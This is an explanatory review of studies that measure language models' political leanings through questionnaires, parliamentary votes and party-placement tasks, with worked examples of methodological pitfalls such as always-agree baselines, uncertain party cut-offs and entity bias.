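A model that agrees with a statement may only be reacting to its wording. To check for this, Ceron and colleagues wrote five variants of every statement: three paraphrases, a negation that added "not", and an opposite that reversed the meaning without using "not". They combined each version with six instructions, such as to judge whether the proposal was "beneficial" or "harmful", and presented the two labels in both orders. This made 17,208 prompts per model. Each model answered every prompt 30 times, giving more than half a million answers.

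An answer had to pass five tests:

- **Sampling:** the model clearly favours one side across the 30 answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of positive answers must exclude both 0.45 and 0.55, which takes about 22 matching answers out of 30.
- **Paraphrase:** the model gives the same answer to the reworded statements.
- **Negation:** the model gives the contrary answer when the statement contains "not".
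- **Opposite:** the model gives the contrary answer when the statement proposes the reverse.
- **Label order:** the model gives the same answer when the two labels swap places.

The six models had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All are now several generations old. The largest, Llama 2 70B, passed the sampling test on more than 80 per cent of statements, while Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XXL passed on about 40 per cent.

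For the tests of wording, the researchers also gave 50 statements and their variants to six students. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A consistent respondent should have a strongly negative kappa for negations and opposites.

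| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

If half of all answers are "agree", the students would have given the same answer to a statement and its negation about 15 per cent of the time, Llama 2 70B 32 per cent and Mistral 7B 45 per cent. Mistral 7B's rate is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students across paraphrases, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation about twice as often.

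The test of opposites may be too strict. Someone who is happy with current tax rates can consistently reject both a tax rise and a tax cut, but would fail the test. Since only statements that pass every test count towards a model's leaning, the test may remove some moderate answers and keep those that favour change.

The filter also leaves each model with a different set of statements. If one model's stable answers mostly concern the environment and another's mostly concern policing, the first may look further left even if the two would agree on every question. Researchers who compare models should also report results for the statements on which every model's answers were stable.

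### Models that always agree

Even stable answers can give a false impression of a model's leaning, because left and centre parties tended to agree with the statements in these questionnaires and right-wing parties tended to disagree. Suppose a left-wing party agrees with 60 of 100 statements and a right-wing party with 40. A program that always answers "agree" matches the left-wing party on 60 and the right-wing party on 40, so it appears to lean left even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

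Ceron and colleagues simulated one model that always agreed and another that always disagreed, to show how much apparent leaning comes from the questionnaire itself. The negation test already removes answers from a model that says yes to everything, but most of the remaining stable answers were "agree", so they analysed agreements and disagreements separately.

A model's disagreements are better evidence of its leaning than its agreements. In the example above, a model that rejected statements at random would match the right-wing party more often, because that party rejects more of them. The real models' rejections matched those of left-wing parties more often. For Llama 2 70B, the matching score was 10 per cent with left-wing parties, 5.1 per cent with centre parties and 2.5 per cent with right-wing parties. The scores are low, presumably because they leave out every statement the model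 accepted.

All the models were closest to the left overall, but the researchers think only the two largest, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, were stable enough to be called left-leaning.

### A bias or a worldview

Three annotators assigned 193 of the statements to eight policy areas from the Swiss questionnaire Smartvote, because a model's agreement with left-wing parties does not show which of their policies it supports. The researchers then scored each model from −1 (consistent opposition to a policy) to 1 (consistent support).

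The medium-sized and large models strongly supported a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, which fits a left-wing label. They also moderately supported liberal economic policy and restraint in public finances. Llama 2 13B and the two largest models favoured law and order, which is more common on the right. The models generally took no clear side on restricting migration.

The finding on migration may not reflect moderate views, because a model can also score near zero if it supports restrictions in some statements and opposes them in others, or if few of its answers pass the tests. Only 16 statements covered migration and 19 covered law and order. The annotators also agreed least about which statements belonged under law and order, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.88 for migration.

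Because of these mixed results, the researchers distinguish a political bias from a political worldview. A model has a bias if its answers reliably favour one side of a particular policy, whatever the wording. It has a worldview only if those answers are also consistent with each other, within a policy area or across several. The researchers conclude that the models had biases but no consistent worldview, and advise caution about assigning any of them an overall leaning.

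This warning is sensible, although its standard for a worldview depends on the left-right line. Support for both generous welfare and tough policing is coherent, and many voters hold both views. Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW), which Rovny and colleagues describe as far left with far-right cultural positions, would also look inconsistent on a single line. The models' answers may be no more contradictory than the party's programme, but one left-right score cannot describe those answers well.

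### Parties near the cut-offs

The division into three groups treats each CHES score as exact, but the scores near 4 and 6 are too uncertain for that. The 2019 wave averaged about 13 experts per country. If they disagreed as much as experts did in 2010, when the average standard deviation on general left-right was 1.1, a typical standard error would be:

1.1 / √13 = 0.31

The 95 per cent confidence interval then extends 0.6 points on either side of the score. A party scoring between 3.4 and 4.6 could belong to the left or the centre, and one scoring between 5.4 and 6.6 could belong to the centre or the right. Only parties scoring from 4.6 to 5.4 are securely in the centre. Pew Research Center uses a narrower centre, from 4.5 to 5.5, and no party would be securely inside that range.

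The British Labour Party's score of about 4 in 2010 is on the boundary, so a new panel would be about as likely to put it on the left as in the centre. The uncertain zones are also wider where experts disagree more. With the 2010 standard deviations and a panel of 13, the margin would be about 0.5 points in Germany and 1.05 in Romania, where even a party with a score of exactly 5 could fall outside the centre.

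One party that changes group can reverse a study's result. Consider a model that agrees with four invented parties as follows.

| Party's general left-right score | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 3.8 | 75% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 25% |

The model's average agreement is 67.5 per cent with the left, 55 per cent with the centre and 25 per cent with the right. If another panel of experts placed the second party at 4.1 instead of 3.8, a change of about one standard error, the same answers would give 60 per cent agreement with the left and 65 per cent with the centre, and the model would count as centrist.

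Researchers can avoid this by using the parties' scores instead of groups. A parabola fitted to the four parties peaks at 3.5 in the first case and 3.6 in the second, so the estimate of the model's position barely changes. Researchers who prefer groups could repeat the analysis with slightly different cut-offs and report whether the result holds.

Grouping parties also hides the differences within each group. The AfD, at 9.2 in 2019, would fall in the same group as a party at 6.1, even though the two are further apart than the two ends of the centre group. A model that shifted from agreeing with one to agreeing with the other would appear not to have changed.

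### German and Danish questionnaires since 2025

Several newer studies compare models with parties directly, without CHES. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe used the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting advice application, for the 2025 federal election. They put each statement 100 times, in German and English, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, xAI's Grok 3 mini and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They measured agreement as the share of statements on which model and party gave the same answer, and counted refusals as mismatches.

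All three models agreed least with the AfD and most with the Greens or the Social Democrats (SPD). The language of the prompt also affected agreement, as the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo show.

| Party | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 58% | 66% |
| Greens | 58% | 84% |
| SPD | 55% | 76% |
| CDU/CSU | 26% | 45% |
| FDP | 34% | 45% |
| AfD | 11% | 26% |

Agreement rose with every party, from Die Linke to AfD, so the change cannot simply be a move to the left or the right. It probably rose because the model chose "neutral" less often in German. The parties seldom chose that option, so a model that stops using it will match all of them more often. Kurtulus and Kruspe describe an earlier Wahl-O-Mat study, by Rettenberger and colleagues, in which German prompts also produced clearer positions. Anyone who compares levels of agreement across languages should first compare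 the number of neutral answers.

Sorting the German parties into three groups would also hide a pattern in the results. If Die Linke, the Greens and the SPD all count as left, the model's average agreement with the left is 75 per cent. But agreement was highest with the Greens and lower with Die Linke, which is further left. This suggests a centre-left position, which a researcher could estimate using the parties' CHES scores. The exact point where agreement peaks is uncertain because the gap between the Greens and the SPD is only three statements.

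In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. They took statements from tests that match voters with election candidates and assigned the statements to an economic and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. These axes resemble the two CHES scales, but positions on them come from answers to the statements rather than from expert scores. All the models were at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

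Statements in such questionnaires are short and leave out costs and legal detail. Chen and colleagues use parliamentary motions instead, and the Swiss study *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares questionnaire answers with votes in referendums.

### The party a model recommends

A model's own answers also do not predict which parties it will recommend to voters. The Danish researchers created fictional voters from candidates' answers and asked chatbots to suggest a party for each. The chatbots recommended the Red-Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. These parties range from the far left to the free-market right, so a left-wing lean alone cannot explain the result. Some models never recommended the Conservatives or Venstre, both established centre-right parties, as a first choice.

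Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used CHES to judge such advice. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election. The voters had stated their positions on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. The researchers then measured how well each party suited each voter:

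congruence = −Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ|

Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on an issue, *zᵢ* is the party's position according to the 2024 CHES scores and *wᵢ* is the importance the voter gives the issue. A score of 0 means perfect agreement. If a voter differs from a party by one point on an issue with weight 5, by three points on an issue with weight 2 and not at all on the remaining issue, the score is −11. This method uses the survey's specific policy questions and needs no cut-offs.

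For just under 70 per cent of voters, the model recommended the party with the best score. By following its recommendation, a slim majority would have gained a closer match than the party they had voted for, while just over 10 per cent risked a worse one. But the model recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW.

One possible explanation is that the model sent voters who wanted both more social spending and less immigration to AfD, when BSW would have suited them better. Part of the gap could come from the benchmark, since experts in earlier waves hardly agreed on Die Linke's position on the environment. In either case, left-leaning questionnaire answers would not have predicted the result. All the models in the Wahl-O-Mat study agreed least with AfD, yet Gemini 3 Flash recommended it too often.

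## Placing a model on the survey's axes from parliamentary votes

Questionnaires such as the Wahl-O-Mat contain a few dozen selected statements, while parliaments vote on thousands of proposals, and the parties' votes are on record. Chen and colleagues use these records for projection. They fit a formula to the parties' votes and CHES scores, then use it to calculate a model's coordinates.

### Three parliaments and ten models

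The researchers collected proposals, which they call motions, from three national parliaments.

| Country | Motions | Period | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

The researchers coded votes in favour as +1, votes against as −1 and Spanish abstentions as 0. The Dutch parties GroenLinks and PvdA merged during the period, so they were treated as one party, with a 0 entered when the two had voted differently.

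The researchers gave the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. The prompt instructed them to vote "for" or "against". On Spanish motions, they could also abstain. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer.

Eight models were tested on parliamentary votes from all three countries: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B, Gemma2-9B and DeepSeek-7B. NorskGPT was tested only on votes from Norway, and Aguila-7B only on votes from Spain. The eight general models came out in 2023 and 2024, and six have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results describe models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

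### From votes to coordinates

With thousands of motions and at most 15 parties, countless formulas would reproduce the parties' scores perfectly, and most would be useless for anyone else. Chen and colleagues therefore use partial least squares (PLS), which compresses the votes into a few summary scores, called components. It gives a motion more weight in a component if the parties' votes on it vary closely with their CHES scores. The final formula is:

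ŷ = ȳ + (x − x̄)ᵀB

Here *x* is the list of a voter's votes, *x̄* is the parties' average vote on each motion, *ȳ* is the parties' average CHES score, and *B* contains one weight per motion for each scale. The formula starts from the parties' average score and moves left or right for each motion on which the voter's vote differs from the average.

The following invented parliament has four parties and five motions. B and C govern, while A and D are in opposition. The last column shows the predictions from one-component PLS.

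| Party | CHES score | Motion 1 | Motion 2 | Motion 3 | Motion 4 | Motion 5 | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + | + | + | − | + | 2.3 |
| B | 4 | + | − | + | − | − | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | − | − | + | + | − | 6.5 |
| D | 8 | − | − | − | + | + | 7.7 |
| *Weight* | | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.77 | 0 | |

Voting for motion 1 moves a voter left, and voting for motion 4 moves it right. Motion 5 divides the opposition from the government, a split that is unrelated to left and right here, so PLS gives it no weight. This is an advantage over principal component analysis, a common alternative that finds the largest differences in voting whatever their cause.

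To test the formula, Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time, fitted the formula to the others and predicted the missing party's scores. The predictions explained 81 to 97 per cent of the variance in CHES scores. If party scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the typical error is about 1.1 points at 81 per cent and 0.4 points at 97 per cent.

This result is impressive because the formula was fitted without the party it predicts. However, it rests on only nine parties in Norway, ten in Spain, and at most 14 in the Netherlands, because JA21 had no CHES score. Adding motions makes each party's voting record more detailed but does not add parties.

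### Where the models land

The models score in roughly the same region in all three countries. In the Netherlands they score about 4 to 6 on economic left-right and 5 to 6 on GAL-TAN. In Norway they are slightly closer to the left and GAL ends, near Labour (Ap) and the parties to its left. In Spain they form a diagonal line, a little further right on economics than in the other two countries. The nearest Spanish parties are the Socialists (PSOE) and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts. Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to be centre-left on economics and liberal-progressive on culture.

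The Dutch GAL-TAN scores of 5 to 6 do not fit this description well, since they are at or slightly beyond the middle of the scale. They also seem to conflict with a second measure, the share of motions on which a model and a party voted the same way. Most models matched left-wing and progressive parties most often, and several of these parties score around 1 to 2 on GAL-TAN. The table shows how often three models agreed with ten of the Dutch parties.

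| Party | Role for most of the period | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-7B | Falcon3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | Opposition | 77% | 74% | 54% |
| DENK | Opposition | 78% | 75% | 58% |
| GL-PvdA | Opposition | 76% | 71% | 59% |
| D66 | Government | 51% | 47% | 56% |
| ChristenUnie | Government | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| CDA | Government | 45% | 42% | 57% |
| VVD | Government | 41% | 38% | 56% |
| BBB | Opposition | 69% | 70% | 52% |
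| PVV | Opposition | 55% | 57% | 49% |
| FvD | Opposition | 50% | 53% | 46% |

Chen and colleagues say the models agreed least with the radical right PVV and FvD, but in their figures, five of the eight models agreed least with the VVD, the mainstream centre-right party that led the government. GPT-4o mini agreed with the PVV slightly more often than with D66, a progressive party that was also in government.

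The results from the other countries also vary more than the overall conclusion suggests. In Norway, GPT-4o mini agreed with the far-left party Red (R) on 72 per cent of motions and with the Conservatives (H) on 24 per cent, but Mistral-7B and Falcon3-7B agreed most with the Conservatives. In Spain, Gemma2-9B and Falcon3-7B agreed most with Vox.

The agreement figures are not an independent check on the map. If the researchers did not rescale the motions before fitting the formula, PLS calculates a voter's coordinates entirely from how often it agrees with each party. In the invented parliament, the formula can be rewritten as:

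ŷ = 5 + 0.96 × (3D + C − B − 3A)

The letters now stand for the voter's agreement with each party, from 0 to 1. The position depends only on the differences between these values, so a voter who agrees often with the left and fairly often with the right lands near the centre.

### Coin flips and constant approval

The formula gives coordinates to any list of votes, even one unrelated to politics. A voter who flips a coin has an expected vote of 0 on every motion, so the expected score is ȳ − x̄ᵀB. In the invented parliament this is 5, the centre of the scale. In a real parliament it would be somewhat different, but it would equal the average party score if the parties' average votes favoured neither side.

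The coin-flipper would also look consistent, getting almost the same centrist score each time someone repeated the experiment. Suppose 2,701 motions carry equal weight and a voter who always takes the left-wing side lands 4 points from the coin-flipper's expected position. The coin-flipper's score would then have a standard deviation of 4/√2701, or about 0.08 points.

A voter who always votes "for" lands at 3.8 in the invented parliament, because the left-wing party A supports 80 per cent of motions and each of the others supports 40 per cent. Constant approval can therefore look like a left-wing lean, as it can with questionnaires. A voter who always votes "against" would land at 6.2.

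Noise can also make a voter with real convictions look moderate. If a voter follows one party but flips a coin on a share *e* of the motions, its expected position is:

(1 − e) × (the party's position) + e × (the coin-flipper's position)

A voter who follows party A on half the motions and flips a coin on the other half would score about 3.7 instead of 2.3. The voter would still agree with A on 75 per cent of the motions, because half the coin flips match A's vote by chance.

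This could explain part of the Dutch puzzle, but probably not all of it. GPT-4o mini agreed with GL-PvdA on 76 per cent of motions. If its disagreements were random errors, it would be voting at random on 48 per cent of motions and following the party on the rest. GL-PvdA is at 1.5 on GAL-TAN and a random voter would be at 5, so the model would score about 3.2, well short of 5 to 6.

A habit of approving motions is a better candidate. Chen and colleagues do not report how often each model voted "for", but we can work it out from their test of reworded prompts, which gives the number of changed votes both as a share of all motions and as a share of the votes that were originally "for". Dividing the first share by the second implies that DeepSeek-7B voted for about 91 per cent of the Dutch motions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Gemma2-9B for 87 or 88 per cent. Falcon3-7B voted for 53 per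 cent, which is close to chance.

A program that approved every motion would differ from DeepSeek-7B on only 9 per cent of them. It would therefore agree with the SP on at least 65 per cent of motions and with the VVD on at most 47 per cent. Such a program would show much of the model's apparent preference for the left over the VVD, even though it ignores the content of the motions.

The same habit might explain the diagonal line in Spain. Models that vote "for" at different rates, regardless of a motion's content, would fall on a straight line between the always-for and always-against positions. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo seem to have opposed very few Spanish motions, and the two models agree with each party at almost the same rate, about 59 per cent with PSOE and 10 per cent with Vox.

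Researchers still need to test these possible explanations. The simplest test would be to add the coin-flipper and the always-for voter to each country's map. If most models landed close to one of these two points, their coordinates would be weak evidence of their politics. Researchers could also randomise a growing share of a real party's votes and measure how fast its position moves towards the centre.

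### What a party's vote contains

The leave-one-out test shows that votes predict party positions, but all the parties in it vote under similar constraints. According to Louwerse and van Vonno (2024), in *Parliamentary Politics in the Netherlands*, the Dutch parliament normally votes on motions by a show of hands, and the members present count as voting for their whole party group. Members of governing parties are expected to support the government. Models lack this discipline, which makes a party's record consistent and probably helps the formula predict its score.

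*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used language models to predict the votes of individual members from descriptions of them. The national party was the strongest predictor of a member's vote.

Votes also depend on whether a party is in government. Opposition parties benefit from a record of voting against the government, while governing parties have to protect their coalition agreement. *Reaching across the aisle*, by Louwerse, Otjes and colleagues, examines more than a decade of votes in the Netherlands and Sweden. It finds that the divide between government and opposition varied with whether the cabinet had a majority, how centrist it was, and whether parties of the left and right were used to governing together.

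According to the animal welfare group Varkens in Nood (2019), the Dutch Labour party (PvdA) took the pro-animal side on 14 per cent of the relevant motions in its last year in government, from March 2016 to March 2017. It did so far more often in opposition, a difference the group puts at 60 per cent. The party's views on animals are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

Coalition agreements can make some votes nearly useless as evidence of a party's own views. Erasmus Magazine's *Showing their colours*, a guide to how Dutch parties voted on higher education, leaves out motions on budget cuts because the governing parties could not easily depart from their coalition agreement.

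This matters for the Dutch results because D66, ChristenUnie, CDA and VVD governed together for most of the period. Their government fell on 7 July 2023 (van Holsteyn and Irwin, 2025, *The Dutch parliamentary elections of November 2023*) but stayed on as a caretaker until July 2024. GPT-4o mini agreed with these four parties on an average of 47 per cent of motions, and with five right-wing parties that were in opposition for most of that time (BBB, SGP, JA21, PVV and FvD) on an average of 57 per cent.

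Opposition parties introduce many motions that the government does not want, so a model that approves most motions will vote much like the opposition. The Dutch opposition included parties from both ends of the spectrum. Since PLS gives little weight to votes that divide government from opposition, as with motion 5 above, such a model could often agree with SP and DENK and still be placed near the centre of the map. This explanation fits the Dutch results better than random noise does.

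Some votes don't divide parties along economic or social lines. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Wijziging van het Reglement van Orde* (2025), an official record of votes on parliamentary procedure, lists a motion that passed with the support of SP, GL-PvdA, D66, FvD and PVV, among others, with VVD, CDA and BBB among the parties opposed. A model's vote on that motion would reveal little about its views on taxes or abortion.

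The choice of motions could also affect the map. Chen and colleagues say they reduced selection bias by including every motion voted on in the period. But Louwerse and van Vonno report that Dutch members introduced more than 5,000 motions a year in the early 2020s, so the dataset's 2,701 motions from three years are probably only a fraction of them. If left-wing opposition parties proposed a larger share of the motions in the dataset than in parliament as a whole, a model that approves most motions would look more left-wing.

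### The same motion from another party

The prompts for the map do not name the party behind a motion. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues added that name to see how much it mattered. The model read the same text as before, but the prompt now called it a motion "from" a particular party. The researchers repeated this with every party in the country's parliament. They define the effect, which they call the Entity Bias Index (EBI), as:

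EBI(x) = (1/n) Σ (R(x, i) − R(−, i)) × 100%

Here R(x, i) is the model's vote on motion *i* when the prompt attributes the motion to party *x*, and R(−, i) is its vote when the prompt names no party. A vote for the motion counts as 1 and a vote against it as 0. An index of −20 means attributing motions to the party lowered the model's support by 20 percentage points.

The published charts show gains and losses of support separately. Losses appear to be a percentage of the motions a model originally supported, and gains a percentage of those it originally opposed. The table shows losses.

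| Party named | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL-PvdA (Netherlands) | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| VVD (Netherlands) | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| PVV (Netherlands) | 21% | 53% | 49% |
| SV (Norway) | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| FrP (Norway) | 4% | 15% | 54% |
| PSOE (Spain) | 9% | 13% | 42% |
| Vox (Spain) | 53% | 57% | 74% |

If this reading of the charts is right, attributing motions to the PVV lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall support by about 45 points, from 87 to 42 per cent, while attributing the same motions to GL-PvdA raised it by about 4 points. This is strong evidence that the model's support depends on party names as well as policies, and the same may be true in virtual elections.

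The reaction does not always follow the left-right line. GPT-4o mini withdrew its support from motions attributed to CUP, a far-left Catalan party, about as often as from those attributed to the conservative PP. Llama2-7B became more supportive of motions attributed to almost any party. Falcon3-7B turned against Dutch motions whichever party they were attributed to, most often when it was GL-PvdA. The paper describes GPT-4o mini's bias against right-wing parties as especially strong in all three countries, but in Norway the model withdrew support from only 3 per cent of motions attributed to the Conservatives and 4 per cent of those attributed to the right-wing populist FrP.

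A negative reaction may also come from reasoning rather than prejudice, because someone who distrusts a party may suspect that its harmless-looking motion is the first step towards something else. The experiment cannot separate such reasoning from dislike of the party's name.

### How well the map survives other checks

To check whether the map depended on their choice of PLS, Chen and colleagues fitted a second formula using ridge regression, which keeps the weights small by penalising large ones. It predicted the parties' positions about as accurately and put the models in very similar places, so the placements are not specific to PLS. However, ridge regression also adds up weighted votes and learns the weights from the same few parties, so it too could put a model that votes at random near the centre.

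Chen and colleagues also reworded the Dutch and Norwegian prompts in five ways. One version added detail, three replaced "for" and "against" with other pairs, such as "support" and "oppose", and one swapped the order of the two options. They report that the models' positions and agreement with parties barely changed.

This reply works well for the two GPT models. Swapping the order of the options changed only 7 per cent of GPT-4o mini's votes in favour of Dutch motions and 5 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. So their approval of most motions is not just a preference for the first option, although it could still be a general tendency to approve proposals.

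The reply is much weaker for some smaller models. Swapping the order of the options turned practically all of DeepSeek-7B's Dutch votes in favour into votes against, and 99 per cent of Falcon3-7B's. DeepSeek-7B's agreement with the SP must have fallen from 74 per cent to 35 per cent or less, so its pattern of agreement must have changed. If its position on the map stayed the same, the formula must give nearly the same score to a voter who approves everything and one who rejects everything.

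Chen and colleagues also measured certainty, the probability a model gave its chosen answer divided by the combined probability of "for" and "against". The GPT models' certainty was usually close to 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of strong and stable ideological commitments. But a model that approves every motion regardless of content could be just as certain.

A better check would be to reverse each motion, as *Beyond prompt brittleness* did with questionnaire statements. Researchers could also analyse left-wing and right-wing proposals separately, as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* does with Swiss referendums to distinguish ideology from a preference for the status quo. That study also builds its political map from the questionnaire answers of 184 members of parliament, which gives it many more reference points than a map based on 9 to 14 parties.

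DeepSeek-7B can serve as a rough stand-in for a voter who always approves. Compared with it, GPT-4o mini agreed more often with GL-PvdA (by 5.2 percentage points), Volt (4.9) and D66 (4.3), but less often with the PVV (by 2.6 points) and FvD (3.7). The divide between government and opposition can't explain this pattern, because D66 was in government and GL-PvdA and Volt were not. The pattern suggests that GPT-4o mini has a progressive lean, which shows mainly in the roughly one in eight Dutch motions it opposed.

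## What language models know about party positions

A language model's vote for a party indicates the model's leaning only if the model can identify roughly where that party stands. Suppose a model's policy answers favour lower taxes, but it misclassifies a free-market party as socialist. It will vote for another party, and using that party's CHES score to measure the model's leaning will treat a factual error as a political opinion.

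CHES scores are public, so a model that places parties accurately may have learned the scores in training. Its placements would then partly repeat the survey, and a close match with CHES would be weaker evidence that the model can place parties independently.

### Which of two parties is further right

In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues tested what GPT-3.5 knew about parties from their names alone. Each prompt named two parties in their original language, with their countries, and asked which was more right-wing in a given year. For the parties around each of the nine European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2019, they compared every pair, both within and across countries. They asked each question seven times and kept the most common answer.

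A Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into a scale. It gives each party *i* a position αᵢ and assumes that the chance of an answer depends on the distance between the two parties:

P(*i* is further right than *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αᵢ − αⱼ)))

Suppose a language model compares three parties, 100 times per pair. It puts B to the right of A 73 times, C to the right of B 88 times, and C to the right of A 95 times. Positions of −1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C reproduce all three results. Only the differences between positions matter, so −11, −10 and −8 would fit equally well. Because the scale has no natural zero and does not run from 0 to 10 as the CHES scale does, researchers compare the two by correlation.

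The example recovers distances because the answers vary. Di Leo and colleagues kept one answer per pair, so a party's estimated position depends only on how many other parties the model puts to its left. If the model orders three parties A, B, C from left to right, B lands halfway between A and C, even if it is almost identical to A. A large gap between two parties on this scale therefore mostly means that many other parties lie in between, although the researchers describe the distances as interpretable.

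### Agreement with experts, voters and manifestos

The table shows how the resulting scales correlated with three other measures of party positions. The GPT-4o figures come from Di Leo and colleagues' online appendix.

| Year | GPT-3.5 and experts | GPT-3.5 and voters | GPT-3.5 and manifestos | GPT-4o and experts | GPT-4o and voters | GPT-4o and manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | – | 0.75 | 0.49 | – | 0.91 | 0.57 |
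| 1984 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 1989 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 1994 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 1999 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 2004 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 2009 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 2014 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 2019 | 0.78 | – | 0.59 | 0.93 | – | 0.64 |

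The expert scores measure parties' general left-right positions. Scores from before 1999 come from older expert surveys, and most of the 1989 scores are interpolations, according to Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) in *JEV versus LLMs*.

Both models' placements of parties agree much less with manifestos than with experts, and the same is true of placements by voters and MPs. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 captures a party's reputation more than the content of its policies. Its scores also failed to track changes in parties' positions between elections. Changes in its scores mostly had no significant correlation with changes in any of the other measures, though those measures hardly agree with each other on change.

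Mistakes about parties with similar positions can still occur when the correlation across a whole continent is 0.9. If party scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the typical error is about 1.1 points at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.6 points at 0.77. Estimates with errors of this size are accurate enough to distinguish a Green party from a radical right party, but often not from a social democratic one.

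GPT-4o's high correlations suggest that its votes in Ricciuti's virtual elections were not due to ignorance of the parties, although those elections gave it the names of politicians instead of parties. Some smaller models know much less. Mistral 7B reached a correlation of only 0.39 with CHES, and Falcon 7B answered "Party 1" every time. If either model voted for a party by name, its vote would reveal little about its politics.

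Some newer models do worse than older ones. In September 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the task with three recent models, running all 347,801 pairs once. JEV, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers and writes no text, had an average correlation of 0.88 with the expert scores. OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna reached 0.84, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.76. All three are below the average of 0.91 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The comparison leaves out the strongest current models, so it provides little evidence of how well the best models can do.

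A model's confidence is a poor guide to its knowledge. GPT-3.5 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 99.97 per cent, yet its scale was clearly less accurate than GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Luna was almost certain of its answer in 74 per cent of comparisons and JEV in 18 per cent, but JEV matched the experts at least as well.

### Placing parties from their manifestos

Models can also place a party by reading what it has written. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 235 manifestos in 21 languages. Each model summarized what a manifesto proposed about one issue in 300 to 400 words of English. Each then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, or declined if the summary gave no position. The researchers did this twice, with and without worked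 examples in the prompt, and averaged the scores (up to 18) for each party and issue.

For most of the six issues, these averages correlated at about 0.87 to 0.92 with the mean scores from expert surveys, including CHES. To estimate the highest correlation one could reasonably expect, Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split an expert panel into two random halves and compared their means, which typically correlated at about 0.90. This estimate is slightly too low because half a panel gives a noisier mean. By the reliability formula given earlier, two full panels would correlate at about 0.95, which is still close to the models' results.

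The models agreed much less with the experts on decentralisation than on other issues. Experts spread the parties across the whole scale, but almost no manifesto argued against decentralisation. The experts must have used information from outside the manifestos, such as what parties did in office. A model can therefore read a manifesto correctly and still place the party differently from its CHES score.

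### Order without distance

Comparing parties may be easier for a model than placing one party on a scale. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested this with seven models, using four Japanese and four South Korean parties and ten policy issues. They left one issue out of the main results. They measured emphasis, the share of a party's manifesto about an issue, and divided it into four levels from "not a stated priority" (below 1 per cent) to "core priority" (10 per cent or more).

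| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party at the exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column shows the score of a program that always gives the same answer. The models did much better than this program when they compared parties, and worse when they placed a single one. Placement scores were low partly because models answered that they did not know, as Claude Sonnet did on over half of the questions. Excluding these answers would raise exact placement only to about 26 per cent.

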